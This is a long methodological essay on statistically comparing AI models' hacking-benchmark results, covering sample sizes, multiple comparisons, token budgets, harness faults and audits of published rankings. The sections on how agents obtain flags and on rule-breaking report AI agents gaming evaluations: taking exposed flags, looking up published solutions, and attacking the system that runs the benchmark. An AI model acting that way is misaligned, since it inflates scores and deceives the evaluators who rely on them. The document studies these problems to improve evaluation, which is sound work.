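The margin should reflect what a difference would mean in practice, such as the smallest gap that would change a decision about access. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified a margin of 5 points on the grounds that the gap between tiers of models was 30 to 48 points. It tested all 28 pairs among eight leading models with that margin and repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points.

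Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because some margin is always wide enough to make two models count as equivalent. In the CTF example, any margin above 21.3 points would do this for A and B. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins of this kind but calls them exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. That description is fair, and the CTF evaluator could likewise say that a 22-point lead for A is unlikely.

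The difference between two models can also be statistically significant yet small enough for them to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared each model's scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with 900 pairs per model. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the equivalence margin of 10 points.

Two models with equivalent pass rates can solve different tasks. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models disagreed on individual questions. Two models that each break 60% of systems may therefore threaten different systems. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence, none of which stated a numerical margin in advance.

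### How many tasks a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Miller's formula gives the number of tasks n needed to detect a true gap δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. V is the variance of the difference between the models on one task. With one run each, V is approximately the share of tasks on which they disagree. (The precise value is that share minus δ², which matters only for large gaps.)

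Suppose A is 5 points better than B and they disagree on a fifth of tasks, so A alone solves 12.5% and B alone 7.5%. Then n is 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 630 tasks.

| True gap | Models disagree on 10% | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 tasks | 3,920 | 5,890 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 240 |

Solving the formula for the gap gives the smallest gap that a fixed benchmark can reliably detect, which is 2.8 standard errors. For 40 tasks and a disagreement rate of 20%, this is about 20 points, so A would have to solve virtually every task on which the two models' results differ.

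If the true gap is 5 points, a 40-task comparison has only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. With one run each, a lead on 40 tasks must be at least 15 points to be significant, so any significant result would be at least three times as large as the true gap.

Repeated runs reduce only the within-task part of V. V is the variance across tasks of the gap between the models' true success probabilities, plus each model's within-task variance divided by its number of runs. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, raising the number of runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the same variances and only 40 tasks, that gap would fall from about 30 to 17 points, and even unlimited runs would not bring it below about 15.

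Showing a match takes more tasks than showing a difference of the same size. Singh's formula for equivalence replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and δ with the margin, which gives about 500 tasks for a margin of 5 points and a disagreement rate of 20%. That is too few for the intended 80% power. Each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of success, but both have to succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time when the models are truly equal. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and gives about 690 tasks. More are needed if the models differ slightly.

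### Ten models make 45 pairs

A leaderboard with 10 models contains 10 × 9 / 2, or 45, pairs. If all 10 models were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, an average of two or three pairs would show a significant difference by chance. If the models' scores were independent, the probability of at least one such false finding would be roughly 60%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value of 0.0011 or less. Under the exact test, the smallest lead that passes is then 11 disagreements won and none lost, up from six won and none lost. On 40 tasks, that is a lead of 27.5 points.

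Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It sorts the results from the smallest probability to the largest, compares the first with 0.05/45, the second with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first result that exceeds its threshold. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, applied it to 90 comparisons between leading models, and 56 remained significant. On one set of tasks in the Rust programming language, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were indistinguishable, but both beat Claude Haiku 4.5. As in this case, the data often support tiers of models but no order within a tier.

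The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient than Holm because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, rather than the chance of even one false finding. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) used it on a language benchmark and separated most pairs of models, but not those with nearly equal scores. A few false findings may be tolerable on a leaderboard, but Holm is the safer choice when deciding whether to relax safeguards on a model.

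The correction for multiple comparisons should cover the comparisons the evaluator set out to make. A developer who planned to compare one new model with one reference model runs one test and needs no correction. Someone who looks through 45 pairs and reports only the most striking one has run 45 tests and should correct for all of them.

The corrections above can handle comparisons among more than two models, but they reduce statistical power, and a 40-task benchmark has little to lose. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintain Inspect Evals, regard robust comparison of more than two models as an open problem in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. They blame the "exponential growth" in pairs, but the growth is only quadratic (20 models make 190 pairs). They are right to warn about leaderboards without error bars, since readers will treat every small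 gap as a ranking.

Evaluators can also put an interval on a model's rank. After correcting for multiple tests, they count how many models are significantly better than it and how many are significantly worse. If two of 10 models are significantly better and three are significantly worse, the interval runs from 3 to 7. The exact test finds no significant difference between any two of the eight models in the 2024 Cybench results, so every model's interval runs from 1 to 8.

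### Why the top score is usually too high

The top model on a leaderboard is probably both good and lucky. Suppose 10 models all have a true pass rate of 60% on a benchmark, and each score has independent run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, close to the earlier estimates for 40 tasks. The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top model would then score about 68% on average, 8 points above its true rate, and lead the last-place model by about 15 points.

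The bias grows with the number of candidates, from about 3 points for the better of two models to 9 points for the best of 20. It shrinks when one model really is far ahead, because luck then has little effect on which model scores highest. Luck in the choice of tasks adds less bias than run-to-run noise does, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's score.

The same thing happens when a developer tries 10 prompts or harness settings and reports the best score. The remedy in both cases is to rerun the winner and report only the new runs. The new score has no upward bias because nobody selected it for being high.

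### Scales that combine several benchmarks

Counting wins is a poor way to combine several benchmarks into one ranking, because it ignores whether each lead is statistically significant. In a hypothetical example from Miller, the model Dreadnought outscores the model Galleon on two of three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead on the third, which has 5,000 questions, is significant.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, places models and tasks on a common scale. In a widely used version, the probability that a model solves a task is

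P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, describes how sharply success depends on ability. With a = 1 this is the "skill minus difficulty" equation from the previous section. Because the software estimates each task's difficulty, it can compare models that took different sets of tasks, provided that enough other models link those sets together.

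Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used a variant that replaces estimated difficulty with the time a human expert needs. He combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks and gave each model one attempt per task. The smaller model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters thought noise was the most likely explanation, because each model had only one attempt per task and there was a shortage of tasks longer than about 10 minutes. A commenter replied that o4-mini also leads or ties o3 on most science and mathematics benchmarks, so the order might be real. A paired comparison on the shared tasks would have shown how strong the evidence for that order was.

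CAISI reports cyber capability on a scale inspired by item response theory, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. (Chess ratings use the same conversion.) A model that solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1) would solve it 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1) with 400 more points. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, which raises a 50% chance to 64% but a 95% chance only to 97%.

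Tasks that a model nearly always solves therefore provide little information about its ability. If a benchmark had 41 equally difficult pass-or-fail tasks, a model that solved about half of them would have a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 106 points. At a 95% pass rate, the interval would be about plus or minus 244 points. Two models 200 points apart could easily get the same score on a saturated benchmark.

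The software carries this uncertainty through to the ranks by drawing thousands of sets of abilities that fit the data and ranking the models in each set. Suppose model X has 1,000 points plus or minus 120 and model Y has 1,100 plus or minus 60. If the errors are independent, the gap is 100 plus or minus 134 points, and Y ranks above X in about 93% of the draws. The evaluator can report that figure, or the range of ranks that covers 95% of the draws for each model, instead of just listing Y first and X second. The draws also have to include task difficulties, because an error in a task's difficulty shifts the estimated ability of every model that attempted it.

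These comparisons assume that one number can describe a model's hacking ability. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 46.9%. But on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and gpt-oss scored 42.2%. On a single scale, the order of these two models would depend partly on how many tasks each benchmark contributed. Even Kimi K3's wider interval, which is based on ExploitBench alone, doesn't account for the possibility that the model is unusually strong or weak at that kind of task.

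## Errors that a confidence interval does not show

The intervals described so far cover only random error, the part of a score that would change if the evaluator drew new tasks or repeated the runs. Collecting more data reduces random error but not systematic error, which shifts the score in the same direction on every repetition.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of tasks of some kind, but the harness cuts off slow commands, and this turns one success in twelve into a failure. The expected score is then 55%. This is how the textbook 95% interval behaves as the benchmark grows:

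| Tasks | Half-width (points) | Chance that the interval contains 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.4 | 90% |
| 400 | 4.9 | 48% |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | Almost none |

An interval from 40 tasks can be wide enough to hide a systematic error in the measured pass rate. Increasing the number of tasks to 4,000 narrows the interval but does not correct the error, so the evaluator gets a precise estimate of the wrong pass rate.

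An error distorts a ranking most when it affects one model more than the other. If a fault that affects slow commands removes one in twelve of a model's successes, a true pass rate of 60% is measured as 55%. A second model with a true rate of 50% that loses the same share scores 45.8%, so the gap shrinks only from 10 points to 9.2. If the second model never uses slow commands, it keeps its 50% and the gap falls to 5 points. Pairing the results task by task doesn't help, because the differences between paired results contain the same error.

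### How much the budget changes a score

The effect of token budgets on hacking tasks is fairly well documented. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests of models released up to November 2025, run with unusually large limits. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and its partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of UK AISI's tasks.

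Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If one laboratory tested such a model with 5 million tokens and another with 10 million, their expected scores would differ by about 5 points, even before random variation.

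A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so ten runs of each of 40 tasks would cost about $4,000 per model. UK AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

In a later post, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the fewest tokens used in a successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, across 78 CTF tasks. A task that would take a human an hour takes millions of tokens, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's simulated company networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

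The post also reports how the token cap affects the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with 80% probability. For the leading models, the horizon is about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. In separate work, UK AISI resampled tasks and runs 1,000 times to compute the 95% bands it published around horizons measured at 2.5 million tokens. Those bands show how far the estimate would move with other tasks and runs under the same cap, but they don't include the sevenfold change from raising the cap.

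Some models gain little from a larger token budget. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the government institutes' tests mentioned earlier, describes an openly released model, called E, that reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Doubling the limit hardly raised E's score, because it mostly repeated actions that had already failed. Reaching the limit in most failed runs is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that the limit was too low.

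The two findings are compatible. Models E and F were weak, with success rates of about 10% on Cybench, and UK AISI says that until late 2025 many models stopped improving early in a run. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether the cap matters from the share of runs that reach it, and has to try a higher cap.

*CT0* argues that a Cybench score reported without stating the budget reflects the budget as much as the model's ability. Its test on Cybench subtasks allowed at most five steps and no extended thinking, so the 56.1% it reports for the strongest comparison model can't be compared directly with a score from a run with millions of tokens.

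### When an equal cap treats models unequally

Kassianik and colleagues recorded what each run had spent at every step. This let them replay the finished runs with the cap lowered from $2.10 to $0.80 and count a run as failed once its spending passed the new cap.

| Model | Cap of $0.80 | Cap of $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
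| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 36 points when both have the lower cap and by 20 points when both have the higher one. Kassianik and colleagues found that success was still rising near the limit, most visibly for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, so a third cap might change the gap again. They ran DeepSeek v4 Pro only with a $0.75 cap, so its 43.9% shouldn't be ranked with the full-budget scores.

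It also matters whether the cap is set in tokens or dollars. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range (a simulated network) cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could buy about 7 billion tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which an equal dollar cap would allow but an equal token cap would not. The model might not make good use of so many tokens, however.

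### Are open-weight models under-tested?

Some users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, complain that government evaluations underrate these models because the evaluators run every model in the same general-purpose harness. An open-weight model may need more tokens than other models, or a harness that keeps its conversations shorter, to perform at its best.

UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability", because it made no special effort to tune the harness for them.

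There is some evidence that tuning matters. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo reports that a good harness closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus. However, he tested bug-finding, and CTF tasks also require a working attack.

The evidence on token limits supports the complaint less. When UK AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before, so the cap of 2.5 million doesn't explain that result. Developers' own figures are not a safe substitute either. The developer of GLM-5.2 placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on its own new software-engineering benchmark.

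The complaint seems right about the direction of the error, but "slightly" is UK AISI's judgement, not a measurement. Someone who knows an open-weight model well could measure the error by tuning a harness for it on other tasks and rerunning the test. The closed models would need tuned harnesses too, since a general-purpose harness may also lower their scores.

The same doubt applies to tests on cyber ranges. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The Wilson interval for one success in ten is 2% to 40%. This interval accounts for chance variation between attempts, but it can't show how many of the nine failed attempts would have succeeded with more tokens.

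### An audit of harnesses and scoring rules

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 10 models. The benchmarks consist of 48,662 questions, not CTF tasks. A model might have to, for example, pick the right answer from a list, rate how severe a vulnerability is, or name the group behind an attack.

The largest effect of a generation setting was on RedSage-Bench, where the official script stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the script cut it off before it answered. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 points.

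In another benchmark, SecEval, the script limited output to five tokens, but the company hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring software then searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough accidental matches to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Because SecEval has 2,189 questions, the Wilson interval around the first score is narrow, from about 0.1% to 0.7%, but it is about 80 points below the corrected score.

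The choice of scoring method can also reverse a ranking. On RedSage-Bench, one method reads the answer from the model's text, and another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% under the first method but loses by 59.2% to 86.6% under the second. With 30,000 questions, each score has a textbook interval of about plus or minus half a point, so both rankings are highly significant. Berriche and colleagues consider neither method better in general.

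They then ran all 10 models through one harness that standardised nine settings wherever a benchmark's purpose allowed it. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. To check whether luck in the choice of questions could explain these shifts, they resampled the questions 5,000 times. Every shift of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples.

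The new ranks may not be the true ones. Berriche and colleagues present their harness as a diagnostic tool and concede that some of its design choices are debatable. The results are also a poor guide to how large such errors are in CTF tests, because many of the failures came from software that had to find a short answer in a long text. A harness that compares a submitted flag with a stored string largely avoids that problem.

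But CTF evaluators face some of the same choices, such as how to count runs that break down. Kassianik and colleagues recorded 76.5% on Cybench for MiniMax M3, counting six runs that ended in connection or server errors as failures. Leaving out those six gives about 81%. They kept them in to measure the service a customer would get, which is reasonable but different from measuring how well the model hacks.

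### What the international joint test found on CTF tasks

The joint exercise by government institutes did vary the settings on CTF tasks. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and an Australian team ran Models E and F on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 CTF tasks. The standard set-up had a temperature of 0.7, ten runs per task, 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running shell commands and Python programs. The teams then changed one setting at a time and analysed the results with HiBayES, UK AISI's hierarchical method.

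Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% (in relative terms) when the temperature was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that this is because only Model F's configuration excluded unlikely tokens from the random draw. The same temperature therefore produced different amounts of randomness in the two models, and a test at 1.15 would have penalised only Model E.

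Seah and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from changing the prompt, but they describe their intervals as wide, so they could have missed a real effect. On InterCode, Model E scored 67.5% with the original prompt and 62.0% with one that asked for more explicit reasoning. If that drop is real, it is big enough to matter in a close ranking.

Removing a tool lowered success rates only slightly, since the models worked around the loss, for example by starting Python from the shell. But working around the missing Python tool raised token use on InterCode about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Under a tighter token cap, losing the same tool could have made both models fail many more tasks.

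The test environment also had faults. In one task, the instructions told the model to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the virtual machine could not download a file that a normal browser could reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode runs and 40% of Model F's.

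With the original prompt, Model E scored 67.5% on InterCode and Model F scored 56.5%, so E led by 11 points. If every flagged failure had been a success, E would have scored about 72% and F about 74%. That assumption is extreme, because keywords are a crude test and the models could still have solved the tasks by other routes. But faults in the environment could in principle account for E's whole lead, and a confidence interval around the lead would not show this.

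### How agents obtain their flags

A harness that checks only the flag also accepts flags that a model got without attacking the target. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench and CTFTiny. For each attempt, they checked where the flag first appeared and whether the model had attacked the target before then. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the logs, and people decided the cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

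The models recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the model got the flag | Share |
|---|---|
| After an attack that appears in the log | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Without either kind of support | 16.2% |

Most of the unsupported cases came from faults in the challenges. In 151 cases, the challenge exposed the flag somewhere the model could read it. The model remembered the flag from training or looked it up in only 17 cases.

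Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered every model's score by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. It also changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings (1 would mean the same order). This change is less dramatic than it looks, because there were only six models and all of them lost a similar number of points. Models with close scores can easily swap places. For example, if models scoring 80% and 78% lost 22.6 and 17.4 points, they would end up at about 57% and 61%.

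The strict rule is also too harsh on some tasks. In a cryptography puzzle, working out the answer by reasoning may be the skill the task should test. The judges also made mistakes. Security researchers who re-examined 92 runs without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" labels and 86.7% of the labels for flags taken from the target without an attack.

Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, 31.0%, but the set-up may have contributed. The median model recovered a flag in only 36% of its Cybench runs. Four of the six models had scored between 72% and 94% in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, although under a different harness. In one Cybench run that Milner and colleagues describe, the model could not reach the target, so it searched the internet and found the organisers' published solution. If the target was unreachable in many runs, shortcuts would account for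 a larger share of the flags recovered.

### Leaked solutions, refusals and rule-breaking

An evaluator can compare old tasks with new ones to estimate how much published solutions in a model's training data inflate its score. *CTFusion* (2026) entered AI agents in five live competitions in 2025 and also ran them on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Milner and colleagues report that the agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. Published solutions may explain part of this gap, but the live challenges could also have been harder, and competition time limits allowed too few runs for reliable intervals.

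Another check is to take away the model's tools. Kassianik and colleagues did this on BOTS v1, an old public set of questions about investigating attacks. Given only the question text, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. With a difference this large, leaks may not cancel out when an evaluator compares two models. The check should be easier to interpret on CTF tasks, because a model is very unlikely to guess a random flag. If it produces one from the task description alone, and the description doesn't contain enough information to work it out, it has almost certainly seen the flag before.

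Refusals can change a score more than any of these other errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Cybench rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the account that Kassianik and colleagues used. The comparison was not controlled, since the runs were on different dates and OpenAI may have changed other things in between. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period.

A refusal should count as a failure if the evaluation measures what an ordinary customer can get the model to do. To measure the model's skill, the evaluator needs runs without refusals. UK AISI repeated the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro had refused, and the Kimi K3 assessment in the next section disabled safeguards. If an evaluator takes such steps for only one of two models, the comparison mixes skill with refusal policy.

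A model may also break the rules of the test, for example by attacking the system that runs the benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that this is especially awkward in security, where cheating takes the same ability that the test measures. The evaluator shouldn't count such a run as a solved task but should still report it, since it may reveal more about the model's ability than solving the task would have.

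### Varying settings, matching them and reading the logs

An evaluator can't compute the size of a systematic error from the scores of a single set-up, and has to change the suspect setting and measure how the scores change. For token budgets, one set of runs at the largest feasible budget can be enough. A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens would also have succeeded under any higher cap, so the evaluator can work out the pass rate at every smaller budget from the same runs. This is only valid if the model has no information about its budget, because a model with that information may change its approach as its tokens run out.

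If both models' curves are flat by the end, a higher cap is unlikely to change the ranking. If one is still rising, its score is a lower bound. UK AISI and Irregular also suggest plotting the cost per success against the budget. That cost falls as more runs have time to succeed, then rises when extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to how much to spend.

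Testing most other settings requires new runs. Suppose model A leads model B by 12 points in one harness and by 9 in a second, but trails by 1 in a third, each with an interval of plus or minus 8 points. Pooling all the runs would give a lead of about 7 points with an interval of roughly plus or minus 5, which looks like a clear win. Reporting the three results separately shows that the lead depends on the harness. The spread across these three results is only a minimum, because untested harnesses could widen it.

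Matching settings removes one source of difference between models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing generations of models at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets. Settings such as temperature can affect models differently even at equal values, so Seah and colleagues advise finding good values for each model in a quick trial on a few tasks. The final test should exclude those tasks, or the chosen settings will look better than they are.

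Someone also has to read the logs, because shortcuts don't work well. Milner and colleagues tested a simple detector that searched for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag. It marked 29.0% of unsupported flags and 28.2% of flags from real attacks as suspicious, so it was nearly useless for telling them apart. A language model can do a first pass over the full logs, with people checking a sample of its verdicts.

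The reviewers should read transcripts of failed attempts as well as successful ones, for every model in the comparison. If they check only surprisingly high scores, their corrections will only lower scores. For the same reason, they should write down the rule for dropping a broken task before they know which model benefits, and drop the task for all models.

Saved logs also let other people recompute the scores under a different rule without paying for new runs. Published descriptions often lack the detail needed to do this. In the eight benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings.

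## What published comparisons of cyber capability support

Government institutes, developers and news outlets publish rankings of AI models' hacking ability, and most of these rankings include enough detail for a rough check. The intervals and probabilities below come from applying the earlier formulas to the published counts, unless a sentence names another source.

### Two evaluations of Kimi models

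In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3. CAISI concluded that the model was less capable at cyber and software tasks than leading US models, "even older models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4". On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 73.5%, Opus 4 scored 46.9% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%. The table of scores has no confidence intervals.

If CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks, an unpaired 95% interval for the gap between two of these models is about plus or minus 20 to 22 points. GPT-5's lead of 33.5 points is well above that margin, but Opus 4's lead of 6.9 points could be due to chance. Opus 4 also leads by 16 points on CVE-Bench, so CAISI may well be right that it is ahead, but the Cybench scores add very little evidence for that.

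For Kimi K3, in July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI used ExploitBench and made two claims about the results.

| Wording | Tasks | Runs per task | Interval reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 is "significantly below" the leading models | 41 | Not stated | 95% bars on overall scores | Holds |
| Kimi K3 "outperforms" GLM-5.2 | 41 | Not stated | 95% bars on overall scores | Plausible, but the totals can't settle it |

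The evidence for the first claim is the number of full exploits, meaning attacks that run code of the attacker's choice. CAISI counted none for Kimi K3 and an average of 20 for the most capable models. Wilson intervals are 0% to 9% for 0 of 41 and 34% to 64% for 20 of 41. (The second treats an average over several models as if it were one model's score.)

McNemar's test normally needs results for each task, but here the totals are enough because Kimi K3 completed no exploit, so every task on which it differs from a stronger model favors the stronger model. With 20 full exploits, the stronger model is ahead on all 20 of those tasks, a split that would happen by chance in about two of every million comparisons of equal models. Six exploits would have been enough for a significant difference. If related vulnerabilities made the 41 tasks the equivalent of 20 independent ones, the intervals would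 be 0% to 16% for Kimi K3 and 30% to 70% for the stronger model, and would still not overlap.

The second claim is closer. The Decoder reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, a gap of 7.8 points. Neither model completed an exploit, so these scores must be partial credit for the earlier stages. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of p can't have a variance above p(1 − p), so the ordinary formula gives a conservative half-width of about 19 points and an interval for the gap of about −12 to +27 points.

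Pairing the two models' scores by task would narrow the interval, possibly by a lot. The gap is significant if the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation below about 25 points, or four of ExploitBench's 16 stages. That seems likely because almost every model gets credit for reaching the faulty code and neither of these two reached the top stage, which limits how far apart their scores can be. CAISI could settle the question by publishing the 82 per-task scores.

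A difference in harness could also produce a gap of this size. When Lee and Brumley moved GPT-5.5 from their own harness to OpenAI's Codex program, it built at least one basic exploit component inside the engine on 20 tasks, up from 13. There are four such components, so the seven extra tasks could add as many as 28 stages. Kimi K3's whole lead over GLM-5.2 is about 51 stages, if CAISI scored the stages equally. The same change of harness gave GPT-5.5 only one more full exploit, so a harness difference is much less likely to explain the gap of 20 full exploits.

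CAISI's warning that Kimi K3's overall rating rests on a single benchmark applies to both claims. Brumley also cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that the results might not carry over to flaws in web applications.

### Other claims from ExploitBench

The results support that article's headline. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on two. Even in the least favourable case for Mythos, where GPT-5.5's two successes were both on tasks that Mythos failed, the 21–2 split gives p < 0.0001. Lee and Brumley's paper has slightly different counts. In its main test, without coaching, Mythos completed 18 full exploits and GPT-5.5 completed none.

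These counts are best-of-three results. Mythos typically succeeded in two of three runs on the 18 vulnerabilities it fully exploited, so its average over single runs would be lower than 18.

Mythos led, but it cost far more to test than GPT-5.5, even with equal turns. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, the Mythos test cost about $36,400 and the GPT-5.5 test in Codex about $3,100, for almost the same number of runs.

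Lee and Brumley also tested coaching, in which the harness sends the model reminders during a run. They write that coaching substantially helps two models build components inside the engine. Kimi K2.6 went from zero tasks to three. If coaching had no effect, a 3–0 split in either direction would have a probability of 0.25, so chance could easily explain the gain. GPT-5.5 went from 13 tasks to 22, and the corresponding probability is between 0.004 and about 0.18, depending on how many tasks it solved both with and without coaching.

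For Gemini 3.1 Pro, coaching cut the number of tasks on which it reached the faulty code from 40 to 29. However much the two sets of tasks overlap, the probability of a drop this large by chance is at most 0.003. But Lee and Brumley also report that connection failures, which ended runs early, roughly tripled, so the drop may have little to do with how well Gemini responds to coaching.

### Ten attempts at one network

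Cyber ranges produce the smallest samples. UK AISI usually gives each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack path.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports three completions for the first version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports six for a later version and three for GPT-5.5. In the joint assessment, CAISI reports one completion for Kimi K3 and six and seven for the two best models.

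Fisher's exact test fits here. McNemar's test requires paired results, and attempt number four by one model has no connection with attempt number four by another. Fisher's test holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly. Three successes against six makes nine in 20 attempts, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed. The first model gets three or fewer in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. Including equally lopsided splits in the other direction raises this to 37%.

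| Comparison on The Last Ones | Completions | Fisher probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later against earlier Mythos Preview | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.37 | Not shown |
| Later Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5 | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.37 | Not shown |
| Second-best model against Kimi K3 | 6 of 10, 1 of 10 | 0.06 | Borderline |
| Best model against Kimi K3 | 7 of 10, 1 of 10 | 0.02 | Holds as a single test |

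The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) presents the rise from three to six as a gain. Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, are better evidence of one. The later version completed it in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version never did. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, a test that combines both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. The later version is probably stronger, but 20 attempts per version are not quite enough to show it.

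The Kimi K3 comparisons need two adjustments, one that lowers the p-values and one that raises them. Fisher's test is conservative with so few attempts, and a common correction that counts only half the probability of the observed split lowers the p-value for 1 completion against 6 to 0.03. But the model with seven completions is the best of four that had solved the range, and correcting for that choice with Bonferroni's method raises its p-value from 0.02 to 0.08. Pooling the two best models gives 13 completions in 20 attempts against 1 in 10, with a p-value of about 0.01 before any such correction. The completions therefore favour the claim that Kimi K3 trails, but not conclusively.

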